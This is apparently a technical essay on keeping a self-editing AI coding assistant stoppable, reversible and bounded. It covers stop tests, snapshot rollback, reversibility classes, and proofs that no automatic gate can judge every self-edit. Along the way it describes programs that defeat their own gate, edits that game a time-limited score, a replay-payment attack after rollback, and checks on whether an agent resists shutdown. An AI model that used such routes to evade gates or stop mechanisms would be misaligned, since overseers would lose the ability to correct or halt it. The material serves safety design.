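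If the running version fails a stop test, rejecting the next edit does not fix it. Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models the same 42 failed programs, for a total of 84 attempts. In 14 of those attempts, both proposed repairs also failed. A gate that kept the current program whenever it rejected the repairs left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases. After a failed stop test, the operator should therefore pause the assistant or return it to a version that passes the current tests.

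A stop request can arrive while the assistant is applying an edit. If *apply edit* closes the old listener before starting the new one, a request that arrives in between reaches neither. Or the old version may receive the request and set `halted`, but a restart at the end of the installation then clears the flag. A test suite that waits for each edit to finish will never trigger these failures. The test program should instead send a request before, during and after every step of the operation, then check that nothing acts after the deadline and that the flag is still set after a restart. Generated edit sequences can cover many more of these timings than an engineer would write by hand.

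The closest evidence on interrupting a system during a lasting change comes from web agents. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users added to, revised or withdrew their instructions after the agent had changed something on a website. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the new instructions with what they had done. An assistant interrupted halfway through installing an edit to itself faces a similar problem, which is a good reason to have a supervisor that the edit doesn't change handle the stop.

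The tests also have to include sub-agents, since the stopping invariant covers everything the assistant has started. The test program can give the assistant a task that leads it to start a background job and a second agent, then stop the assistant and check that all three have stopped. It should also apply an edit after the second agent starts and before the stop request, because an agent that version 12 started may still be running under version 13, which may have no record of it.

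As of early December 2026, no published study appears to track whether a system keeps complying with stop requests as it repeatedly edits itself. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case, a deployed agent called Hope that made 1,085 changes to its own code and prompts over 161 days. A supervisor outside the editable code reads the operator's stop command before Hope does and ends Hope's whole process tree. This stops sub-agents on the same machine but not a copy on another one.

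Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the agent resisted shutdown in no recorded episode. They do not report how many times anybody tried to shut it down, so we cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Ten successful stops, for example, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Because the supervisor does the stopping, even a long record of successful stops would mostly be evidence about the supervisor, and would not show whether the agent was still willing to stop after editing itself.

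The missing study would not be hard to set up. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps its earlier agents in an archive, so researchers could run the same stop tests on every ancestor of its best agent and see whether compliance changes from one generation to the next.

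## Undoing a change

When the coding assistant fails a stop test, its operator will usually want to go back to an earlier version. The second of the operator's three invariants says that this is always possible. For every accepted change from version $v$ to version $v'$:

1. the archive holds a snapshot $s_v$ of $v$;
2. restoring $s_v$ yields a version that behaves as $v$ did.

The two parts are postconditions of two operations, *apply edit* and *restore*:

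$$\{\text{version} = v,\ s_v \in \text{archive}\}\;\; \textit{install } v' \;\;\{\text{version} = v',\ s_v \in \text{archive}\}$$

$$\{s_v \in \text{archive}\}\;\; \textit{restore } s_v \;\;\{\text{version} \approx v\}$$

The first triple's precondition includes the snapshot, so the fixed checker must confirm that the snapshot exists and is readable before it installs anything. In the second, $\approx$ means "behaves like". The operator can apply an edit, revert it and compare the files, but identical files do not guarantee identical behaviour. A harness can be safe with one model and unsafe with another, as found by So and colleagues. A snapshot of the prompt, tools and code therefore restores the old version only if the old model is still available, and a provider may have withdrawn it.

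Restoring a snapshot must also leave the rest of the assistant's state unchanged. If the snapshot included the `budget` and the `halted` flag, a rollback would give the assistant back edits it had already used, and might restart an assistant the operator had stopped. The archive must stay intact too, because an operator who goes back from version 12 to version 7 may find version 7 worse and want version 12 again.

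### Three layers

Suppose version 12 contains a faulty edit and runs for three days before anyone notices. In that time it has rewritten its notes, changed forty files in the company's code and emailed nine customers. Restoring version 11 does nothing about the files or the emails. The operator has three layers to deal with:

- **the assistant's own state:** its prompt, tools, code and notes;
- **its working environment:** the files, databases and running programs it works on;
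- **external effects:** messages, payments and anything else it has changed outside that environment.

The main distinction in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) is between an agent's context and the state of the world. The context is data, so a program can always truncate it to an earlier point. The state of the world can be restored only as far as the agent's past actions allow. A better planner or a more capable model cannot remove this limit, because neither can reverse an action such as sending an email.

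Few systems offer a way to undo a change. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep lasting state and found that, as of June 2026, only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism. That count combines restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the number that can undo outside effects is almost certainly lower. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after something had gone wrong, or what resources it took.

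### Snapshots of the assistant's own state

Exo, which lets an agent rewrite its harness during a task, came out after that survey. Its operator can roll back the agent's code, stored data and working environment separately. Restored code must pass the guardian again, as new code does. Exo keeps earlier versions of notes and other stored data after each update. It adds the rollback to the protected history, so the agent can still look up what it tried and how that failed.

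With separate rollbacks, the operator could restore version 11's code and keep three days of good work on the files. But version 11's code has never run with version 12's notes, and it may misread them if version 12 changed their format. After a partial rollback, the operator should therefore test the combination as if it were a new version.

A frozen program cannot roll itself back. Krentsel and colleagues point out that recovery then depends on something independent that can stop the program and start a replacement. Preserving every snapshot is a safety property, but it does not ensure that anyone can use the snapshots.

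Restoring an agent's notes may not make it behave as it did before. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's whole memory after each new entry. To test it, they had the agent process all of a long conversation, then asked it in ordinary language to go back to an earlier point. The agent then had to answer questions as if it had never received the later information.

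A test on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, scored how closely the answers of three small open models overlapped with the correct ones. When the memory was left unchanged and the model was only told to go back, the models scored between 0.9% and 2.8%. Restoring a snapshot raised the scores to between 31.3% and 38.5%. An operator should therefore not rely on telling an assistant to disregard a bad note.

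The restored agents were still wrong more than half the time, probably in part because the system had to infer from the request which snapshot to restore. On this benchmark, it picked exactly the right one only 20.5% of the time. The coding assistant's operator can avoid this error by requesting a version by number. ChronoMem's rollback also deletes all snapshots later than the restored one, which would break the undoing invariant because the operator could not return to the deleted versions.

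### Undoing work in a shared environment

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, extend snapshots to the files an agent works on. Their system records the model's context and the state of its workspace whenever the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point to return to. The system then reverts changed files, restores deleted ones, removes new ones and cuts the context back to match. It also adds a summary of the failed attempt so that the agent does not repeat it. Zhuang and colleagues compared strategies on two models, and with both, agents that could rewind completed more long engineering tasks than agents that carried on or started again.

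The summary is useful for finishing a task, but it makes the restored agent slightly different from the old one. An operator who rolls back because of a safety fault may prefer to keep the summary in a log, where it cannot influence the restored agent.

Snapshots of an environment are often incomplete. Krentsel and colleagues note that a snapshot of a Docker image, a common way to package software with everything it needs, leaves out the memory of running programs. Restoring the snapshot therefore does not recover a background job that was halfway through its work.

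Restoring a saved copy can also undo too much if other people use the same environment. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all four variants of the test. A cautious rule, which restored the file only if nobody had touched it since the agent's edit, left both edits in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

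The alternative to a snapshot is an *inverse operation*, which undoes one change and leaves the rest alone. Zhai and colleagues call an action $a$ reversible if there is an action $a^{-1}$ such that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was:

$$a^{-1} \circ a = \text{id}.$$

Deleting a file is the inverse of creating it. But this definition assumes that nothing happens in between. If a colleague does $b$ after the agent has done $a$, the operator needs something stronger:

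$$a^{-1} \circ b \circ a = b.$$

Undoing $a$ should leave the world as it would be if only $b$ had happened. This works when $a$ and $b$ affect different paragraphs, but it fails if $b$ depends on $a$. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row.

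An inverse can also undo the wrong change. An agent saved a change in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, and a colleague then saved another. The command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's change from the branch's history and left the agent's in place. Checking that the latest change was still the agent's prevented this.

The assistant's edits to itself have the same problem. Suppose edit 7 was faulty and the assistant has since made edits 8 to 12. If edit 9 uses a tool that edit 7 added, then removing edit 7 alone breaks edit 9. Restoring the snapshot from before edit 7 is safer, but it also discards five later edits that may have been good.

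Zhai and colleagues prove that when a user changes an agent's instructions partway through a task, the least wasteful choice is for the agent to go back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions. The proof assumes that going back further always wastes more, and that only actions without an exact inverse can conflict. On a simulated benchmark, an agent following this rule did about as well as one that started over, and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The coding assistant's operator can follow a similar rule by restoring the last version before the first faulty edit.

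### Compensating for external effects

An email has no inverse. The usual answer comes from databases, where a long job may involve several systems that cannot all wait for one another. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, credit it to Garcia-Molina and Salem, who described the *saga* in 1987. A saga divides the job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and gives each step a compensating action $C_i$. If the job fails after step $k$, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

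$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_k,\ C_k,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

Suppose the coding assistant rents a server, installs a corrected website on it and sends the address to the company's testers. If the next step fails, the assistant tells the testers to ignore the address, removes the website and cancels the server. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps rely on earlier ones. If it cancelled the server first, testers would visit an address that no longer worked.

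Compensation does not restore the old state. The company still pays for the hours it used, and the testers have read two messages instead of none. The postcondition is only that the result is acceptable, so somebody has to decide in advance what is acceptable. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the server company doesn't allow cancellations.

A rollback can even add new external effects. Ding and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent restored from a checkpoint repeats a payment request but writes it slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as a new payment. AgentRewind avoids this for steps before the checkpoint because it reads them back from its log instead of running them again. For steps after the checkpoint, the agent has only its own summary as a record that the payment went through. The coding assistant therefore needs a list of its external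 effects that no rollback erases, and the program that sends payments and emails should check this list before sending anything.

It is often better to delay the effect. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes that an agent's effects should become visible only after its work has passed validation. The assistant's emails could wait in an outbox for a day after each edit, and the supervisor would delete the drafts if the operator rolled the edit back. During that day, an email is a file in the working environment, where changes can be undone exactly. The drawback is that customers get their answers a day late.

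### Reversibility classes

To decide which actions need a delay or an approval, the operator has to sort them by how well they can be undone. Zhai and colleagues use four classes:

- **Idempotent:** the action leaves the world unchanged.
- **Reversible:** it has an exact inverse.
- **Compensable:** it has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or the cost is prohibitive.

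The name of the first class is a little misleading. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is all their formula requires. Setting a flag to "on" satisfies the formula, but it changes the state if the flag was off. Their description is the one to use, because it requires that nothing changes.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how far they can be undone, and suggest a policy for each. An agent may take R0 actions (no effect) freely, and R1 actions (restorable) if it reports them afterwards. For R2 actions (compensable), it must ask first or stay within an approved budget. It must ask every time for R3 actions (hard to recover), and should never take R4 actions (irreversible) on its own. An action is in R1 only if somebody has recorded the previous state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without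 anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Here is how five of the coding assistant's actions come out under the two schemes:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | idempotent | R0 | none needed |
| Edit its own prompt | reversible | R1 | restore the snapshot |
| Rent a test server | compensable | R2 | cancel and pay for the hours used |
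| Remove a colleague's access to the code | reversible | R3 | grant access again |
| Email a customer | compensable | R4 | send a correction |

The prompt edit is in R1 only if the checker has first confirmed the snapshot. The schemes disagree about the last two actions. Removing access has an exact inverse, because an agent with the right permissions can grant it again. Waghmare and Sufi still put all changes to access in R3, perhaps because restoring access does not undo the harm to a colleague who was locked out during an emergency.

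Zhai and colleagues ask whether a correction to the email would be good enough, while Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the recipient can unlearn what it said. A correction is good enough if the email gave the wrong date for a software update, but not if it contained another customer's password. An operator who cannot tell in advance what an email will contain should use the stricter class.

These labels are judgements that people can easily get wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then rated 148 of them with an AI system's help, and agreed with the draft on 75, rated 67 as harder to undo and rated six as easier. Some labels also hold only in certain circumstances. The draft listed saving a change in Git as restorable. In tests, the recommended undo command worked in the ordinary case, but if the agent had saved the change in the middle of merging two lines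 of work, the command lost the record that a merge was under way.

Kang and colleagues use a similar classification to block actions before they happen. Their system, POLAR, looks up each proposed action in a hand-written catalogue and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step:

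$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

Suppose the catalogue scores restoring a file at 1, cancelling the server at 0.9 and emailing a customer at 0. A job that restores the file and cancels the server scores 0.9, and adding the email lowers its score to 0. POLAR blocks anything below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three domains. Average task scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. The gains were largest for weaker models handling airline bookings. The score of the strongest model in that domain fell from 0.66 to 0.54, presumably because POLAR blocked actions that the model would have got right. POLAR also only predicts the undo sequence, without running it to see whether it works.

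### When the last good version is no longer good

Even if the snapshots are complete and restoring them works perfectly, the operator still has to choose one. The natural choice is the last version that passed all its tests, but tests can become out of date. Zhang and colleagues have already shown this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, with experiments on programs that must check for permission. They also show what happens when somebody restores a version that passed outdated tests.

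Suppose the coding assistant, like some of the programs in those experiments, saves money by storing its last permission. A full check costs 12 units and reading the permission's version number costs only one, so the assistant repeats the full check only when the number changes. The company then introduces delegation, so that a manager can give a developer permission and the developer can pass it on to the assistant. If the manager withdraws the developer's permission, the assistant loses its own, but its version number stays the same, so the assistant keeps acting on a permission it no longer has.

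In the experiments, a fixed language model repeatedly edited a program of this kind, usually to make it cheaper. Each round produced two new candidates. One set of tests decided which programs were eligible to run, and a hidden set measured how they behaved. The test environment kept its own record of every protected action, so a program could not hide a violation. A program could not score well by refusing everything either, because full correctness also required it to complete the work it was allowed to do.

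After four rounds, Zhang and colleagues changed the rules in 72 such runs. From each run, they took the most recent program that had passed the complete old test suite and tested it under the new rules. It acted without permission in 20 runs, made other errors in 15, and was fully correct in the remaining 37. Returning to the last version that passed would therefore have failed almost half the time. The original program was correct in all 72 runs because it still did the full check.

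A safe version in the archive does not help if the system doesn't select it. In a second set of 48 runs, Zhang and colleagues used parts of two existing search systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 cases, old scores kept an unsafe program in use even though the archive held a correct one, and the same 22 programs were still in place after 100 edits. GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing in all 22 cases. On a different task, built around a real policy engine, the failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the fault does not seem limited to one model.

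The archive supplies both the program that runs and the program that the next edit starts from. The operator has to re-test the one that will run. In the 72 runs, Zhang and colleagues tried re-testing each separately. When they re-tested only the starting point for edits, 22 runs still ended with an unsafe program in use, as many as with no re-testing. When they re-tested only the program that was to run, no runs ended that way, even though some edits still started from unsafe programs.

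### What runs after every candidate fails

A gate can also detect a fault and leave it running. Many gates use what Zhang and colleagues call the keep rule. If $w_{g-1}$ is the current program and $A_g$ is the set of programs that pass in round $g$, counting the current one and the new candidates, then

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty.} \end{cases}$$

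The second line keeps the current program even though it has just failed at the gate, because $A_g$ is empty only if the current program has failed too. The rule does prevent a failed replacement from being installed.

This can go on for a long time. In a follow-up with 198 runs, Zhang and colleagues found 346 rounds that ended with an unsafe program in use after full testing had begun. In each, the gate rejected the current program and both candidates, and the keep rule then ran the same code again. All but one came from runs that used Qwen3 Coder as the editor, a weaker model that often failed to produce a repair. A better editor makes this rarer, but the gate still needs a rule for what to run when it rejects all three programs.

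The alternative is to fall back on a version that works. In all 14 attempts in which both of a stronger editor's proposed repairs failed, returning to the original program restored safety, but the original was known to be correct. In another experiment, a new rule required a receipt for each action. Every program in the archive failed, including the original, so the only safe choice was to pause. The editor produced a working program in the first round in 23 of 24 runs and needed two rounds in the other. Until then, the keep rule ran an unsafe program, while the pausing rule ran nothing.

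Old versions are also useful as a starting point for repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave three weaker editors 42 faulty programs. When the editors kept revising the faulty code, 14 programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with one when they started from the original each time. Stronger editors repaired nearly everything either way.

### A version that passes, or a pause

The undoing invariant is therefore too weak by itself. It guarantees that the operator can return to any earlier version, but each of those versions passed the tests that were in force when the gate accepted it. Let $T_t$ be the tests in force at time $t$. What the operator needs is

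$$\text{at every time } t, \text{ the running version passes } T_t, \text{ or the assistant is paused.}$$

A fixed checker can maintain this by following the same procedure whenever somebody proposes an edit, changes the tests or runs a scheduled re-test:

1. If the current version fails, or the tests have changed, pause the assistant.
2. Run the current tests on the current version, any proposed ones and, if these fail, the versions in the archive.
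3. If at least one version passes, run one of those.
4. If none passes, stay paused until somebody supplies a version that does.

The proof is again by induction. The first version passes the first tests. If the invariant is true before one of these events, then afterwards the assistant is either running a version that has just passed or not running at all. The proof relies on the stopping invariant, because a checker that cannot stop the assistant cannot pause it. Step 2 also relies on the undoing invariant, which ensures that there are archived versions to choose from. Without an archive, the system would still be safe but would spend more time paused.

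This is a safety property, so an assistant that pauses forever satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues' editors recovered within two rounds, but the programs were small and the new tests showed the editors what was wrong.

The invariant also depends on how good and how recent the tests are. Even after re-testing, a few of the programs in these experiments acted without permission when new combinations of events came up. The researchers also introduced each new rule and its tests together, whereas a company might change the rule on Monday and the tests on Thursday. For those three days, the assistant would pass all the current tests and still act without permission.

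Self-modification was still beneficial with these precautions. In their largest study, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 starting points for 12 rounds. Without the extra safeguards, the programs reduced their work by 60.9% on average, but only 193 ended fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and saved 43.4%. With rollback to a version that passed the current checks, or a pause if there was none, all 288 were also correct and saved 43.5%. Some of these savings were easy to find because half of the original programs contained unnecessary checks.

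The figures also leave out the cost of testing. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was still lower than the original program's, by about 35% with rollback and 37% with full testing. Proper testing may therefore not be worth its cost for an assistant that edits itself every few minutes, which is a reason for it to edit itself less often.

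### What no rollback can undo

Suppose the faulty version 12 posted a customer's password on a public page. The operator can restore version 11, delete the post and change the password, but cannot make people forget what they read. Changing the password makes the old one useless, but there would be no equivalent step if the assistant had published somebody's medical history. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later.

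Other people may also have acted on what the assistant did. A customer who read that a bug was fixed may have started using the software again. To find out who needs a correction, the operator must know which emails version 12 sent and which of its notes each email was based on. Ding and colleagues call this requirement rollback traceability, meaning that every action links back to the records that justified it. The coding assistant's list of external effects should also give the version responsible for each entry.

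Nobody can reverse a disclosure, so the protection has to come before the action. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks whether an agent has read any data during a session. If it has, the guard treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of agents at work, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that asks before every change would have done so in 18.

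All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web page request as a possible leak, since the address can carry stolen data. Across 1,209 ordinary recordings, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The guard would have added very little to the operator's work compared with the simpler rule, but both would have interrupted the operator about 1.6 times per task.

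## Limiting what can be changed and how far the search goes

Because some damage is permanent, the operator also has to limit in advance what the assistant could turn into. To make the third invariant precise, which restricts the assistant's edits to itself, the operator sets three limits:

- **What the assistant may edit.** The prompt, notes and tools are open. The stop listener, the gate and the code that manages the archive and the budget are closed, and every byte of them must stay as it was in version 0. Only this code may update the stored snapshots and the number of edits left.
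- **How much it may search.** It may make at most 20 edits. For each edit it may try five candidates, and the checker evaluates each candidate for at most ten minutes.
- **How far it may get.** Every version must belong to a set $G$ that the operator fixed beforehand, such as all versions with a prompt under 2,000 words and no new permissions.

If $e$ is the number of edits so far, the bounded-search invariant for a version $v$ is

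$$\text{closed}(v) = \text{closed}(v_0), \qquad e + \text{budget} = 20, \qquad \text{budget} \ge 0, \qquad v \in G.$$

The system can run *apply edit* only if it has stayed within the limits on candidates and evaluation time. A fixed checker can enforce most of these limits by comparing files and counting, much as the Infinity Machine's kernel limits the files and running costs of each edit.

The set $G$ matters because the reachable set, which contains every version the assistant could arrive at through accepted edits, can be enormous even when the search is short. Suppose the open part consists of 40 on/off settings, each edit changes one of them, and the gate accepts every edit. Within 20 edits, the assistant could reach any version that differs from the original in at most 20 settings, which is about 619 billion versions. It will try at most 100 candidates, but nobody knows in advance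 which ones, so an invariant has to hold for all 619 billion. Testing each for one second would take almost 20,000 years.

### Choosing what to open

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, let an agent revise its own internal checks but not the final scoring or the records that determine the result. For robots, they also recommend keeping emergency stops, limits on force and speed, and authorisation checks out of the agent's reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against letting systems in production change their own weights. It would let them write new skills only from already approved tools, on the grounds that such skills cannot exceed the agent's original scope.

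That last claim is too strong. If the coding assistant has one approved tool for reading customer records and another for sending email, it can write a skill that emails the records to a stranger without needing any new permission. Wei and colleagues list checking how such combinations behave as an open problem.

Other designs limit the kinds of change an agent can make. In *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), an agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself only if the change stays within its approved goals, adds no permissions, has measurable success criteria, is limited in time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve changes to its mission or privacy policy. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) can adjust only a threshold that forces an edit, a limit on its steps, and its strategy guidance.

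Even if a system cannot change its weights, its other changes still need to be checked. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety in systems that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one case, the rate at which an agent completed unsafe tasks on a computer rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

### A program that defeats its gate

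Within the open part, the operator wants a gate that accepts every good edit and no bad ones. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can do this for all programs, and they checked the main proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

They give each program a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when run on the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let $p$ be the current program, with a score of 0, and let the gate $V(p,q)$ return "accept" or "reject" for any proposed replacement $q$. The gate must always finish. Now consider a program $q$ that works as follows:

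1. Compute $V(p,q)$, the gate's decision about $q$ itself.
2. If the decision is "accept", output 0.
3. If the decision is "reject", output 1.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement, so this is a false acceptance. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that a program like $q$ can refer to its own code.

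The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Once $p$ is fixed, "scores higher than $p$" is such a property. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also uses Rice's theorem to rule out a general test of whether a modification is an improvement.

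Moser and colleagues go further than Rice's theorem by constructing the program that defeats the gate and showing that an easier task is also impossible. In this task, the checker only has to find one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the code that generates the list. The list can then consist of copies of $p$ and one program that outputs 0 if the checker selects it and 1 if it doesn't. The checker therefore either selects a program that is no better than $p$ or misses the one that is.

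Neither randomizing the gate nor hiding its code avoids the problem. If a gate that flips coins erred at most a third of the time, a program could simulate it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem does not apply to human reviewers, because they are not programs that always finish, but it also gives no reason to think they would do better.

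All of this concerns the worst case, so the theorem does not imply that the coding assistant's next edit will be hard to judge. Ordinary edits don't contain a copy of the gate.

### What finite budgets restore

The argument depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the operator limits the running time of each candidate to $T$ steps, the number of candidates to $B$, and the time to generate each one to $T_E$. The checker can then simply run everything. It never selects a candidate that fails to improve the score within $T$ steps, and it finds an improvement if there is one among the $B$ candidates, provided they were all generated in time. The whole search takes at most about

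$$T + B\,(T_E + T),$$

which is under two hours for five candidates with ten minutes each to generate and evaluate.

The program $q$ no longer works because it would have to run the entire search inside itself. The search takes longer than $T$, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of edits that each raise this score while lowering the true one. Take ten tasks and a limit of ten minutes per task. Version 0 solves all ten, but needs eleven minutes for each. Every edit makes the assistant fast at one task and unable to do another:

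| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that measures the limited score perfectly accepts all five edits. The damage occurs without any self-reference or deception by the programs. Allowing fewer edits would not reliably contain it either, because a single edit could make one task fast and break the other nine, raising the limited score from 0 to 1 while lowering the true score from 10 to 1.

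In this example, an evaluation with a limit of twelve minutes would expose the loss immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the short limit for everyday decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

### Rejecting some good edits

The theorem rules out a gate that makes neither kind of error, but a gate that makes only one kind is easy to build. A gate that rejects every edit makes no false acceptances. A more useful gate accepts an edit only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed program can check, as in a Gödel machine. If the proof system is sound, this gate also makes no false acceptances.

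It misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that $q$ beats $p$ under the simple score requires proving that $p$ never outputs 1. If $p$ runs forever, watching it for a finite time can't show that it never outputs 1, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of this kind.

This trade-off suits the operator's invariants, because the gate must never accept an edit that breaks stopping but can sometimes reject a harmless one. For example, a rule that rejects any change to the stop listener's file also rejects a spelling correction in a comment, but checking it only requires comparing bytes. That rule alone doesn't guarantee that stopping works, because an edit elsewhere could prevent the listener from starting. The operator would also have to block changes to the code that starts the listener, or have a separate supervisor handle stopping.

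According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), if the total risk has to stay bounded over many changes, a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe with some error is far less useful than one that verifies them.

### Guarantees about versions that do not exist yet

So far the gate has had a particular candidate to examine. An operator might prefer to know that safety will survive the next change before anybody has checked the result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* applies Rice's theorem to this question. Recall that $\Phi(x)$ is the program that $x$ turns itself into. Consider the property

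$$x \text{ is safe if and only if } \Phi(x) \text{ is safe.}$$

If what $\Phi(x)$ does depends only on what $x$ does, this is again a property of $x$'s behaviour. The theorem assumes that $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and that $\Phi$ turns it into another unsafe program. So some programs have the property and others don't, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether $x$ has it.

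The theorem does not prove the article's conclusion that nobody can algorithmically certify lasting safety unless the system's behaviour has stopped changing. In the article's example, "safe" means that a program finishes on every input, and $\Phi$ turns every program into one that finishes on no input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows that the next one will not be. The property is undecidable in this example only because it is undecidable whether the present version is safe. For some other rules of change, the question stays undecidable even when the present version is known to be safe.

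A system can also keep changing and still have a lasting guarantee. Suppose the coding assistant may rewrite its prompt forever, but all its emails pass through a fixed filter that blocks any message containing a password from a given list. Then no version can email one of those passwords. According to the article, the theorem may no longer apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. The operator limits changes in this way by closing part of the assistant to editing.

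Tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee. The article describes a series of versions in which version $t$ behaves correctly only on the inputs $0, 1, \dots, t$. If the test suite for version $t$ contains exactly those inputs, every version passes all its tests but is still unsafe. Such a series is unlikely to arise by accident, but passing every test does not rule it out.

Checking every case of a fixed, finite system is possible in principle but often impractical. The article compares this to chess, which is finite but far too large to search completely.

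### How flexible the reachable versions may become

The size of the reachable set also affects whether the operator can trust measurements of performance. Wang and colleagues study this using the program described earlier, which separates two classes of points with polynomials and may raise their degree $d$. They group all the classifiers that reachable versions could use into one *reachable family*, and measure its flexibility by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For polynomials in one variable of degree at most $d$, the VC dimension is $d+1$.

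Suppose the program has 11 data points whose labels come from coin flips, so every classifier is wrong half the time on new points. A polynomial of degree 10 can still fit all 11 labels. If the gate checks only the error on those points, each increase in degree looks harmless or beneficial, and the measured error falls to zero while the true error stays at 50%. With 1,001 points, the same thing happens by degree 1,000, so more data only delays the problem if the degree can keep growing.

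Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee near-optimal results from enough data, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable family is finite.

The resulting rule has two gates. The capacity gate accepts only versions whose classifiers all lie in a family fixed in advance, with VC dimension at most $K$. The validation gate requires the measured error on separate data to fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is the improvement the operator wants to guarantee and $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any classifier in the family. Even if the old version's measured error is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the new version's is too low by $\varepsilon$, the true error still falls by at least $\tau$.

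Up to a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. To get a feeling for the numbers, set the constant to 1. With a maximum degree of 9, $K$ is 10. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.036. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by about 8.2 percentage points. With a maximum degree of 999, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.32 and the error would have to fall by about 64 points, which is impossible for a program that starts with an error of 30%. So the capacity cap makes it possible for the validation gate to accept anything at all.

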